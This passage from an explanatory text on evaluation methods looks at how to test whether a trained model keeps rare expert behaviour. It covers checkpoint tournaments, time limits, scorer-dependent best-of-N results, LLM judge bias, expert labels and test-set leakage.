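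The tournament misses smaller losses of expert behaviour. In the running example, the model that ignored the experts gives B a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.0915, a factor of only 1.83, so the two models tie at N = 2. Comparing checkpoints also can't reveal the loss if all of them have lost the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for any a between 0 and 1, the winner's coverage profile at N^(1+a) is at most of the order of

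(best candidate's profile at N^a) + 1/N^(1−a) + log(|Π|/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of checkpoints and n the number of held-out records. With N = 100 and a = 1/2, the middle term is 0.1, twice the size of a 5% minority. A more elaborate tournament removes this term by also comparing the checkpoints on answers sampled from them, but it requires at least one checkpoint to be fairly accurate on every possible answer. Since these guarantees concern the pooled data, a developer worried about experts should also run the tournament on expert decisions alone.

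### Results that are easy to misread

A short time limit can make slow behaviour look unskilled. When this happens, the gap between models shrinks as the limit grows, as Guo and colleagues found on one robot task. They recommend reporting success at several limits, or successes per unit of time. The second measure still penalises slowness. With a 100-second limit, policies trained on the weaker operators' demonstrations achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of time.

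Best-of-N results depend on the scorer as well as the model. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) had a small language model answer 512 mathematics questions 32 times each, then used different scorers to pick from the same answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer at random | 20.9% |
| Perfect scorer | 77.2% |
| Scorer with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
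| Scorer with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Scorer that checked only the format | 21.3% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |

The model did not change, so a gain of this kind is not evidence that training preserved expert behaviour. In the running example, a perfect scorer choosing from 25 samples would find B 72% of the time even with the model that ignored the experts. Applying the same scorer to both models shows how much of a gain comes from training.

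The final grade should come from a separate, trusted measure. Hou's early tests measured accuracy with the training reward, which checked only format, and showed nearly 100% throughout training. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on the raw scores of language-model judges produce too many false positives, even when the judges agree closely with people. Arawjo recommends having people grade a subset and using their grades to correct for the judge's bias.

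Expert labels may be based on experience or reputation instead of results. In Guo and colleagues' robot data, for example, the labels "Better" and "Worse" reflect how experienced the operators were. If the people labelled expert do no better than others on similar cases, or if a model predicts their decisions more accurately without succeeding more often, the test is measuring how closely the model resembles certain people rather than how skilled it is.

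Test cases that leak into the training data can make a model appear to have learned a rare behaviour when it has only memorised examples. Variants of an example are harder to spot than exact duplicates, which are easy to remove. In Chang and colleagues' study, one set of 313 validation examples came from 229 original questions, so the researchers put all variants of a question on the same side of the split. The equivalent for chess is to split by game and check for repeated opening positions.

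Two signs of leakage are an implausibly low loss and a sharp drop in performance on newly collected cases. In the running example, the experts' choices vary enough that no model could average a loss below 0.42 on their decisions, except by luck or by having seen the answers. The true minimum is unknown for real data, but the expert-only reference model gives a rough idea of it. For tasks with checkable answers, the developer can also generate problems that the model cannot have seen, as in Dragoi and colleagues' datasets.
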